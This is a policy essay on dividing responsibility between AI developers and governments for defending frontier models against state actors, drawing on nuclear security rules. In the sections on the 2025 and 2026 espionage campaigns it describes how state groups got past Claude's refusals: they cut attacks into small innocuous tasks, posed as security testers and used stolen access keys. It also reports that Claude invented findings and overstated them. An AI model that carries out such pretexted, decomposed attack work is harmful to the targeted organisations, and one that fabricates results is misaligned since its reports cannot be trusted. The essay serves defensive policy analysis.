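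But legislators could have required developers to protect against the ordinary state operations that SL4 should stop, and said who was responsible for the rest. American nuclear regulation does part of this by expressly relieving plant operators of the duty to defend against attacks by enemies of the United States. The AI laws have no such provision, so a developer can leave states out of its framework even if no government has agreed to deal with them.

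Without passing a new law, the EU could make developers at least partly responsible for defending against states. The AI Office could decide that developers of the most capable models must expect state attacks, and fine one that had not prepared for them. A court might still have to decide how much protection is adequate.

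## Which state threats does nobody cover?

Open-weight and home-built models are the clearest gap. Once a state has such a model on its own computers, no developer or safety institute can stop the state from using it. On the other four routes, developers do part of the work and governments help in places, but no government has publicly taken on the whole task for any of them. A route is covered if somebody has accepted the task, can do it and visibly does it. It is partly covered if somebody does a useful share of the work, whether or not they have to.

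### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known case of account misuse looks a lot like the front company in the earlier example. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

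The operators wrote software that cut each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan.

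Anthropic estimated from the speed and number of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Humans chose the targets and decided when to break in, when to use stolen passwords and which data to take.

The attack went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and contacted the authorities. It later improved its filters for hacking and began work on earlier detection. Anthropic doesn't name the authorities or describe anything they did, so it is unclear from its account whether any agency pursued the group or protected the victims.

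Anthropic ended the group's access to Claude only after the group had got into several networks. There is also some evidence that the group had given other teams access to those networks, and closing Claude accounts would not have removed those teams from the victims' systems.

Outsiders have questioned how much the case proves. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), of the University of Surrey, report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and largely open source, but considered the coordination and volume new. Claude also exaggerated its findings and invented some, including passwords that didn't work, so humans had to check its results. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the campaign happened, but they suspect that AI developers, which need enormous investment, mix product announcements with alarming claims about their models' abilities.

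A bigger problem is that outsiders can check very little of the report. Anthropic named no victims, published no technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, and didn't set out its evidence for blaming China. Only Anthropic has the logs behind the 80 to 90% estimate. By September 2026 the company was calling the campaign "suspected" state-sponsored. That may be looser wording, but the Chinese state's role is best treated as Anthropic's judgement.

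### The Russian campaign of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides better evidence for a Russian case. Anthropic calls the group involved GTG-20006 and considers it consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the United States and the United Kingdom link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and drone companies.

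The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out the product's design and suppliers. To reach people who were hard to attack directly, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and tried to infect guests' phones and laptops. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

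AI agents did much of this work. Some of them checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malware and, when they had, rewrote it until it went undetected. Defenders could once slow a group down by publishing a way to detect its tools, because the group then had to build new ones. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now be able to replace their tools faster than defenders can detect them.

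Microsoft's findings support part of this account. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had linked the hotel attacks to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* adds that Microsoft concluded in August that AI had helped with a significant portion of the group's operations. Anthropic also published technical indicators this time, which other defenders can compare with their own records. The claim that the AI was Claude still rests on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's only statement about the governments' role is that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate.

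Other developers have found state-backed users. In February 2026 Google reported that groups backed by China, Iran and North Korea had used its Gemini models to research victims, write phishing emails and plan attacks. Google disabled the assets of a China-based group and another group it had not yet attributed, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*.

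### A job that companies do without owing it

Anthropic's 2025 framework excluded states that targeted the company, and its current one has no threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic still employs a team that looks for state hackers among its users, and its usage policy forbids hacking by anyone. The team's work therefore doesn't depend on the framework, which sets no minimum for the team's staffing, its speed or the share of state users it should catch.

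Anthropic writes that it has "a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of our services". This is a self-imposed duty to report. Martin reports that David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how well the team does its job. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases for the report, and Martin points out that the company gave no figures for the overall scale of misuse. Anthropic caught one Russian group, but it could be catching nearly all such groups or missing ten for each one it finds.

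The cases reveal some weak points. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the job into small pieces across several sessions. Other attackers used stolen access keys, which made their activity appear to come from a legitimate customer. One political hacker ran a campaign this way for a month. A state could do the same, and a check on the account's owner would find a real company with a clean record.

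Anthropic also says that an attacker's sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation. In a campaign against about fifty organisations, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. A developer that wanted to deal with criminals and leave states to the government would often have to investigate a case before it could tell which kind it was, and by then it would have done much of the work.

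### Theft by hackers and insiders

Developers have controls against theft, such as Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop a state trying to steal its model weights. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American security agencies to help industry protect advanced AI, and prosecutors have brought espionage cases over AI trade secrets.

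No state appears to have been publicly caught stealing a frontier model's weights. The closest case in Anthropic's 2026 report is a Russian-speaking criminal operation that attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted to use an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen ways to reach one. It stole other companies' keys, but Anthropic says it never reached the model or Anthropic's own systems.

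The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a theft becomes known only if someone notices it and discloses it. The developer or its cloud provider might notice a large transfer, but a bribed engineer with a legitimate reason to handle the weights might leave nothing unusual in the logs. An intelligence agency might find the weights on a foreign server, but telling anyone could expose how the agency gained access to that server.

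If the developer does find out, concern about customers and investors gives it a reason to keep quiet. The EU's Code would require it to tell a regulator, but California's law might not, and neither would require it to tell the public. None of the AI laws requires an intelligence agency to disclose anything.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence is worth. Before hearing any news, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a state has stolen a certain model. If it has, there is a 10% chance that the public would know by now. Given that the public has heard nothing, the chance of a theft is

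(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80) ≈ 18%.

So the lack of reported thefts has lowered the observer's estimate by about two percentage points. If the public learned of nine out of ten thefts, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 2%.

This also distorts any comparison between the routes. Account misuse happens on the developer's own servers, and several developers publish what they find there. We therefore know far more about account misuse than about theft, but that doesn't mean states prefer it.

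### Distillation

Anthropic says it has disrupted distillation campaigns by seven Chinese AI companies since February 2026. It attributes the largest, which involved more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, to Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

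Anthropic blames companies for these campaigns, not the Chinese government, so they count as a state-level threat only if the government directed and funded them. States could benefit from them either way. A distilled copy doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards, and Anthropic says its research found that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. Alibaba and Moonshot, two of the accused companies, publish open-weight models, so any government that wants what they copy may be able to get some of it.

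According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One customer, probably connected to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance footage of someone they were tracking. Another was working with data from an agency linked to the Russian defence ministry. Both apparently didn't know they were using an American model, and Anthropic would be unlikely to have accepted either as a customer.

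Developers defend against distillation by looking for patterns across accounts, requiring proof of identity and showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The US government has warned about the problem, but developers do the daily work of detecting it.

There is some evidence that safeguards can stop a skilled opponent. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards therefore shifted part of the problem to a competitor.

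### Open-weight and home-built models

If a capable state can download a good model and remove its safeguards, the safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT may make little difference to it. How much difference they make depends on how good the downloadable model is. In February Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the closed ones. The power-grid unit cares about hacking, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, with that of leading closed models.

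Woodward and Rogoyski summarise the results of two tests. The first asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, but the best closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. The second test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

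The lag varies by task, so a single figure would be misleading. In March, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company. If the two simulations are about equally hard, Kimi K3 did in July what no public model could do four months earlier. But it was still far behind at writing serious exploits for a modern browser.

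The testers had also switched off the closed models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Outside the test, a state with an ordinary account can therefore use either a stronger model that may refuse its requests, and whose developer may monitor the state and ban it, or a weaker model without these restrictions.

The weaker model may often be enough for a leading cyber power, which employs people who can write exploits and needs the model mainly for speed and volume. Such a state can also combine models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), Google found an attack system connected to several frontier models and to models on local machines, so losing one account would not necessarily stop it. Google did not identify the operator as a state, but it also found a group linked to China building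 its own automated attack system, probably for espionage.

Still, safeguards can make a difference even when they can't stop a capable state, because they can make it choose between a worse model and the risk of exposure. The groups behind the 2025 and 2026 campaigns chose Claude although they could have downloaded another model, so they presumably thought Claude was better or easier to use. That choice let Anthropic see their targets and tools and warn some of their victims. Anthropic would have seen none of this if they had used a local model.

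Withholding a model may matter much more to a state with a modest programme. Anthropic describes how one subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude as the main engineering workforce to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards and bypasses a legal requirement for court orders.

A cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic does not say whether a government was behind the cell, but the cell's resources make it a useful comparison. Within hours of a test launch that apparently failed, the cell asked Claude why. Losing Claude might have hurt either project as much as losing most of its programmers.

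These programmes could use an open-weight model, but running the best ones takes money. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. That is far more than fits on one AI chip, so a poor state would have to buy or rent many chips or use somebody else's service.

Timing also matters, because a developer can do most to hinder such a programme before the programme has built what it needs. Mali's platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but not the surveillance. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that work without Claude.

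Governments have done little about states' misuse of open-weight models. Safety institutes test some of these models, but testing doesn't withdraw the weights, and the American pre-release testing programme reportedly excludes them. Few states can build a frontier model, since the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running such systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. This doesn't restrain those two countries. Russia is a leading cyber power without a leading AI developer, which may help to explain why its spies were using Claude.

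### Coverage of the five routes

In the table, "documented" means an official text or a second source supports the statement. "Claimed" means its only source is an interested party.

| Route | What developers do | What governments do | What has happened | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account misuse | Claimed: find and ban state users. Unknown: how many they miss | Documented: test models. Unknown: what they do with developers' tips | Documented: Russian spies used AI. Claimed: they used Claude, and so did a Chinese state group | Partly covered, by developers |
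| Weight theft by hackers | Claimed: limit access and outgoing data | Documented: US agencies have orders to help. Unknown: what they have done | Unknown | Partly covered against ordinary operations; no public sign of cover against a top-priority one |
| Theft by insiders | Claimed: require a second person's approval; plan to search logs | Documented: prosecute after the event. Unknown: whether they warn developers about recruits | Documented: espionage cases over trade secrets. Unknown: any theft of weights for a state | Partly covered |
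| Distillation | Claimed: detect patterns, block requests and ban accounts | Documented: a US warning. Unknown: any action against the culprits | Claimed: campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Unknown: whether the state directed them | Partly covered, by developers |
| Open-weight and home-built models | Documented: some publish weights, and Kimi K3's safeguards failed to prevent attempted attacks | Documented: test some models. Unknown: any means of stopping a state that has one | Claimed: Mali's intelligence service runs its platform on local models | Uncovered once the state has the model |

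### Uncovered, or covered in secret?

Most of the unknowns in the table are about governments, and some of those governments may be doing the work in secret. Some public evidence could distinguish secret work from inaction without exposing an operation. A government can publish a directive that gives an agency the task, or a budget that pays for it, and keep the details secret. A legislative committee with access to classified material can confirm that it has reviewed the work. An agency could also publish how many warnings it gave developers in a year. If none of this ever appears, secret work is still possible, but a large and lasting programme becomes less plausible, since such programmes need money and usually some oversight.

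Developers could also provide evidence by saying where their leads come from. Anthropic credits the research project All Eyes on Wagner with the tip that exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. It says its own investigators discovered the Yemeni cell, and in its 2025 report it describes detecting GTG-1002 itself. These accounts are slight evidence that agencies were not the source in those cases, though an agency might have asked Anthropic not to mention its help.

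Agencies can sometimes speak openly. According to Help Net Security, the FBI warned on November 13, 2026, that attackers had been using ARTEX, a publicly available AI hacking tool, since at least August against finance, government, defence, energy and other sectors. The warning helps potential victims whether the attackers are spies or criminals, and anyone can see that the FBI issued it.

Another drawback of secret help, even when it works, is that developers don't know whether they're getting it, so they can't rely on it when deciding how much to spend on vetting staff. An agency that has been catching employees recruited by foreign states could also stop without telling the developer, which may not find out until its model weights have been stolen.

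## How could the duty be divided so that someone holds it?

In the 1960s, the US government set out in writing how the duty to protect nuclear power plants was divided. A plant's owner must stop attackers up to a certain strength, while the armed forces and security agencies deal with the country's enemies. No such division exists for AI. A similar one could work for the theft of model weights if it specified how strong an attacker developers must be able to stop and required a named agency to act against stronger ones. Developers would remain responsible for account misuse, because only they can see it.

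### The reactors at Turkey Point

In 1966 Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed reactors, to consider whether Cuba might bomb them. He worried less about 1967 than about the four decades the company expected to run the plant. The AEC refused, as was its practice, and in September 1967 it made that practice a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13.

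The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts licence applicants from having to take measures specifically to protect a plant against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The commission kept the rule after it took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission.

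Siegel challenged the rule in court and lost. *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1968) lists the AEC's three reasons for the rule. First, a civilian company can't predict how an enemy will attack or design a plant to withstand every possible attack. Second, the country has traditionally left defense against enemy attack to the military, so that all citizens share the burden. Third, much of the relevant information is secret, and discussing the rest at a public hearing would be unwise.

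According to the judges, the AEC had decided that a duty to withstand foreign enemies would "stifle utterly" the peaceful use of atomic energy. They held only that Congress had given the AEC enough authority to make that decision and leave enemy attack out of licensing. They did not rule on whether anyone would defend Turkey Point.

In its notice of the rule, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) called protection against enemy acts "a responsibility of the nation's defense establishment" and of the agencies in charge of internal security. This passes the first test of a handoff, because a government body stated in writing that the duty was the government's. It also passes the second test easily, because the armed forces already existed and had a budget. But nobody promised the Turkey Point nuclear plant its own air defences, and the AEC described enemy attack as a risk that the whole nation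 shares.

The exemption also has limits. According to the D.C. Circuit, Congress expected companies to keep nuclear material from being lost or diverted, and to keep it away from people loyal to other countries. Copying a model's weights is much more like diverting nuclear material than like bombing a reactor, so nuclear law gives less support than the wording of 50.13 suggests to a developer that wants to leave stopping state thieves to the government.

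### The attack that an operator must withstand

Nuclear plant operators must defend "with high assurance" against a design basis threat, a general description of possible attackers. The description has been in federal regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers attackers who bring explosives, arrive by land or water, have inside help, use vehicle bombs or attack the plant's computers.

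Much of this dates from after September 11, 2001. In April 2003 the NRC ordered operators to prepare for a stronger attack. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC defined this as the largest attack a private security force could reasonably be expected to fight off, and gave the industry 18 months to comply. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles further from the plant and screen employees more thoroughly.

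Congress then told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise the regulation itself and listed twelve factors for it to consider, including suicide attacks and help from several employees. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) added attacks by several groups at several entry points, bombs on boats and cyber attacks, but left out attacks from the air. A campaign group had petitioned for shields that could stop a jumbo jet, but the NRC thought tighter security at airports and on airliners would protect plants better. It thus gave operators its reason for leaving out the threat and indicated who should deal with it.

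The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains that the rule defines attackers only by what they can do, regardless of their identity, sponsorship or nationality. Guards must be ready for a team of a given strength, whether or not a foreign government sent it. Defining the threat this way is the rule's most useful feature for AI. An AI developer needs a rule like this even more than a power plant does, since Anthropic has found that an attacker's sophistication no longer shows who is behind an operation.

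Dividing the duty by the strength of an attack can leave a gap, however, because an attack may exceed the design basis threat without coming from an enemy of the United States. The NRC itself says that the two categories are not equivalent. Several commenters on the 2007 rule found the division between operators and national defence ambiguous, and some asked why an organisation like al-Qaeda didn't count as an enemy. The NRC rejected these comments, replying that 50.13 was mainly about attacks that only a foreign military could typically carry out, and that the NRC could raise the design basis threat if private guards became more capable.

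Public Citizen, an advocacy group, went further in a court brief, arguing that the ability of a private security force should play no part in defining the threat a plant must defend against. The objection is serious because attackers don't limit themselves to what the guards can handle. If a regulator sets the standard by the guards' ability, it must make sure that somebody else can stop a stronger attack. Otherwise the operator can comply fully and still leave the plant defenceless against such an attack.

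Federal rules address part of this problem for sites that rely on police or other outside forces to stop attackers. Another section of the eCFR requires the operator of such a site to delay the attackers until help can arrive, give the responders information about the site and offer them training. The operator must also describe the responders' role in its security plan in enough detail for the NRC to judge whether the arrangement will work. This comes close to a handoff that a regulator can check in advance.

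Written rules that divide responsibility can still change. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed to replace many detailed security requirements with performance goals. The agency estimates savings of $45 million to $52 million a year, nearly all of it for the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) warns that plant owners could "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists. The agency says in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that it would keep protections strong while focusing on credible risks. The critics could read the proposal and object before it took effect, whereas an AI developer can rewrite its own framework without asking anyone.

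### Defence contractors and infrastructure owners

Defence contractors must themselves guard against foreign spies. A company that wants to do classified work must follow the government's National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, and such rules exist mainly because of foreign intelligence services. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission plans to align its own rules on classified information more closely with this manual. So a nuclear company with access to secrets may rely on the air force to defend against an enemy's bombers, but it must still protect those secrets from the enemy's spies.

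The government clears a defense contractor's site and staff, and the contractor runs the security from day to day. If the contractor fails to do this properly, it can lose its clearance and therefore the work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, points out that the Pentagon also stations inspectors from its Defense Contract Management Agency inside contractors' factories. This arrangement works largely because the government is the customer, so it can require security in the contract and pay for it in the price.

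That gives the government less influence over AI developers, which sell mostly to other customers. According to the same proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Spending all of that on security would have covered only a tenth of the hypothetical $2 billion defence in the earlier calculation. Contractor rules would also apply to the classified work rather than to the model, so the copy on a military network would be well guarded, but a spy could try to steal the same weights from a commercial data centre.

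The owners of power grids, pipelines and water systems are in a weaker position than contractors or nuclear operators. Agencies warn and advise them, and some sectors have security rules, but no general rule sets out which attackers an owner must stop and who is responsible for stopping the rest. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Lohn (2026) mentions both the theft of US government personnel records and the incursions into American critical infrastructure by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group. The theft of the records shows that government control does not guarantee a good defence.

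AI developers are in much the same position as these owners. They get some help and some orders, but neither they nor the agencies can cite a text that defines where the developer's duty ends.

### What AI would need

The nuclear industry's division of duty depends on a written boundary between the operator's duties and the state's, a regulator that checks whether the operator fulfils its duties, and a state defence against the threats that fall outside them. AI has no such written boundary, and it has only parts of the regulation and state defence.

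The voluntary testing framework that the White House drew up in the summer of 2026 might have set a boundary, but only the participating companies may read it. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that even companies that work with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

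The nuclear industry shows that this much secrecy is unnecessary. The NRC publishes a general description of the attackers and keeps details such as their exact weapons in restricted documents. It showed drafts of those documents to an industry body and two state governments that had the right clearances and a need to know. Everyone else could comment on the public text, and the agency received 919 comments. An AI rule could likewise publicly require developers to withstand a hundred-person operation lasting a year, while the methods the attackers might use stay classified.

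The United States also has no regulator for the security of model weights, although Conner describes the system that has developed since the June 2026 executive order as de facto licensing. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, while the agency also wants to use these models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974. Europe's AI Office has a regulator's powers and can check a developer's defences, but it commands no intelligence service, so it can't supply the protection that requires one.

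State defence is the hardest part to copy. The armed forces protect Turkey Point partly by threatening to retaliate, which works because everyone would notice an air raid and would probably know who ordered it. A theft of model weights may leave no trace, and the developer may never learn who did it. The government would have to warn developers about planted employees, help them expel intruders and set a policy for punishing the thieves. American agencies have been under orders since June 2026 to help protect advanced AI, but the public cannot tell whether a developer that calls for help will get it.

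Not all three of the AEC's reasons apply to AI. Stopping a state's top-priority operation may well be impracticable for a company, but Gekker and colleagues think private money could pay for security against ordinary ones. The military has traditionally dealt with foreign armies, but companies have long had to protect their own trade secrets, including from foreign spies. The problem of secret information does apply to AI, and the NRC's restricted documents are a practical answer to it.

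A rule for AI could therefore require developers to withstand OC4 attackers, whoever sends them, and make a named agency responsible for helping against anything stronger. It would need a transition period, since developers are probably two or three years away from SL4. It could also borrow the nuclear duty to delay an attacker until help arrives. Suppose that a model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and that the developer limits the data leaving its secure network to 10 megabytes a second. Copying the weights would then take at least

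1,400,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per second = 140,000 seconds,

or about 39 hours. At one megabyte a second it would take about 16 days.

If the developer notices after twelve hours, it can cut the connection itself, but it may still need an agency to tell it whether the intruders have another way in, which other companies they have attacked and whether they have an accomplice on the staff. The agency should have a deadline for answering, as developers do for reporting incidents. The limit would not stop an employee who walks out with a storage device, so the rule would have to cover insiders separately, as the nuclear rule does.

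Public Citizen's objection applies here too. It may not yet be possible to stop an OC5 operation, so naming an agency might make it answerable for protecting the weights without making them safe. That would still be an improvement, because the agency would have to report that it could not do the job to ministers or Congress, who could then decide whether to pay for more protection or restrict the models that need it.

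Account misuse has no real counterpart in nuclear power. A reactor's customers receive electricity and can't use the plant to attack another country, but an AI developer's customers can do roughly that with its models. A rule modelled on 50.13 should therefore keep developers responsible for monitoring accounts, and require agencies to answer when a developer asks who is behind a suspicious one.

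### Current proposals

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president who announced this would pass the first test of a handoff, which no American government has clearly passed for AI. Passing the second test takes money, and only Congress can vote new funds. A president can create a task without new funds, as one already has with the clearinghouse for software flaws. A policy that rests on one president's orders is also easy for the next to cancel.

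Gekker and colleagues spread the work more widely. The experts they consulted ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority and sharing information about threats and incidents as the second. They ranked public-private partnerships sixth and a tamper-proof device for holding model weights eighth. The government would deter attackers, vet staff and help pay for protection that companies can't justify commercially.

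The experts also ranked the measures by cost-effectiveness. Sharing information comes sixth on that list and second for importance, so it is a reasonable place to start. Specifications for top-tier security testing come second for cost-effectiveness, but Irregular, which employs three of the authors, sells such testing. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias, but governments should still ask somebody without a commercial interest before spending money on the testing.

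CSET asks for less. It wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how to make the highest levels of security achievable for companies, and the Department of Homeland Security to lead preparations for emergencies caused by AI. DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the military and the intelligence agencies, would pay for work on making models easier to secure, such as a programming interface that lets customers use a model without making its weights easier to steal. CSET also proposes a secure line for employees to tell the government when their company isn't keeping its commitments.

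Many of these measures need no new law, and CSET expects existing budgets to cover many of them. That makes them quick to adopt but easy to neglect. CAISI, for example, would take on more work with its small budget. CSET's plan would give developers more help without specifying what they had to achieve in return or which help they could count on.

The work on SL5 aims to make a state-proof defence possible. In *Security* (2025), a talk given in May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that the group wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years, which would be by May 2028. That goal is well ahead of Gekker and colleagues' estimate of five years or more. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests housing the most sensitive parts of a national AI project in purpose-built data centres designed like fortresses. A voluntary standard costs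 little to write, but full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars, and most of that would probably have to come from taxpayers.

Somebody would then have to make developers use such sites. Belfield suggests that governments could let a company assemble large numbers of advanced chips only if it followed the rules on security and testing. Every frontier developer needs those chips, so the threat of losing them might work better than a fine.

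*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* comes closest to the nuclear model. It would have federal agencies and the Energy Department's laboratories publish a scale of hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. This would supply a regulator and a public standard, but the scale would only rank how dangerous models are. Unless the safeguards also specify how strong an attacker they must stop, a developer would still not know when defending against a state becomes the government's responsibility.

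| Proposal | Who does what | Who pays | Legal power | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman and colleagues | The president makes developers' security a national responsibility | Congress would have to vote any new money | The president's existing powers | The next president can cancel it |
| Gekker and colleagues | Agencies deter, vet and share intelligence; developers run the defences | Government and developers together | Existing security powers, plus new standards | Many separate projects, with no single body in charge |
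| CSET | The NSA and CAISI explore stronger security; Homeland Security prepares for emergencies; research agencies fund new defences | Existing agency budgets for many measures | Mostly existing powers | Help stays optional, and CAISI is small |
| SL5 facilities | Experts write a standard; developers or the government build and run the sites | Undecided, but probably taxpayers for the largest sites | None yet; Belfield would use access to chips | Years of work, high cost and concentrated power |
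| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Agencies set hazard levels; resident examiners check; developers defend | Developers, at least for their own safeguards | Probably a new statute | No stated limit to the developer's duty |

### The price of government protection

Government vetting would exclude some good researchers. A US security clearance is normally open only to citizens, while AI developers recruit worldwide. The checks can also be intrusive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes random drug and alcohol tests in the nuclear industry, along with fatigue rules that limit working hours. The agency now proposes letting companies escort construction workers instead of enrolling them in the testing programme. A developer could do something similar by letting uncleared researchers work with a model through supervised tools that never expose its weights. But they would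 still learn much of the know-how, which the developer couldn't take back.

Vetting also creates files that a foreign intelligence service would want. A researcher's file might list debts, relatives abroad and past mistakes, which would help a recruiter decide whom to approach. The danger is realistic, since personnel records have been stolen before, as Lohn mentions. If the government vets thousands of AI researchers, it takes on a duty to protect their files as well as the weights.

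Government inspectors and testers need enough access to a model to judge the developer's defences, but every additional copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. An agency should test a model on the developer's own systems where it can, and should not keep the weights afterwards. That would also make it harder for the agency to use the model for purposes the developer never agreed to.

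Some secrecy is unavoidable if agencies share intelligence, but secrecy about the rules themselves is harder to justify. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute told The Morning Dispatch that if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them, "we wouldn't know". Secret rules can also favour the companies that helped write them, since a small developer can't prepare for a requirement it has never seen. According to CSET, too much secrecy could also lead other countries to misunderstand what the United States is doing.

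In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of advanced AI whatever anyone argues, because the security risks are real. He fears this will leave the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and he looks for security measures that distribute some of the power. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly want their proposed rules for automated AI research to avoid creating any new regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

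By this test, a published standard with independent examiners does better than government-owned data centres, and both do better than an unpublished agreement between the White House and the largest developers. A duty to warn developers about spies does best, because the agency can perform it without any control over the model.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how badly a partnership with the government can go. The company had a dispute with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) over military uses of its models, and export controls followed in June. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days because of the government. It calls for options between inaction and a complete shutdown.

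Both conflicts reveal a weakness in any defence that depends on goodwill. The government that is supposed to protect a developer is also its customer and can punish it. If the two disagree over how the military may use a model, the developer has reason to worry that the government will stop warning it about spies, and it may hesitate to let government testers into its network. A foreign intelligence service could benefit from such a dispute. Neither conflict was about guarding model weights, however, and there is no public evidence that any agency stopped warning Anthropic about spies because of them.

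Congress could reduce this danger by making the protective duty independent of any contract. A law could require a named agency to warn developers about threats to their model weights, whether or not those developers sell to the military. It could also require an inspector general or a congressional committee to check that the agency does so. The armed forces don't stop defending southern Florida when the government has a dispute with the region's electricity company. A hostile administration could still pressure a developer in other ways, but withholding a warning would be illegal.
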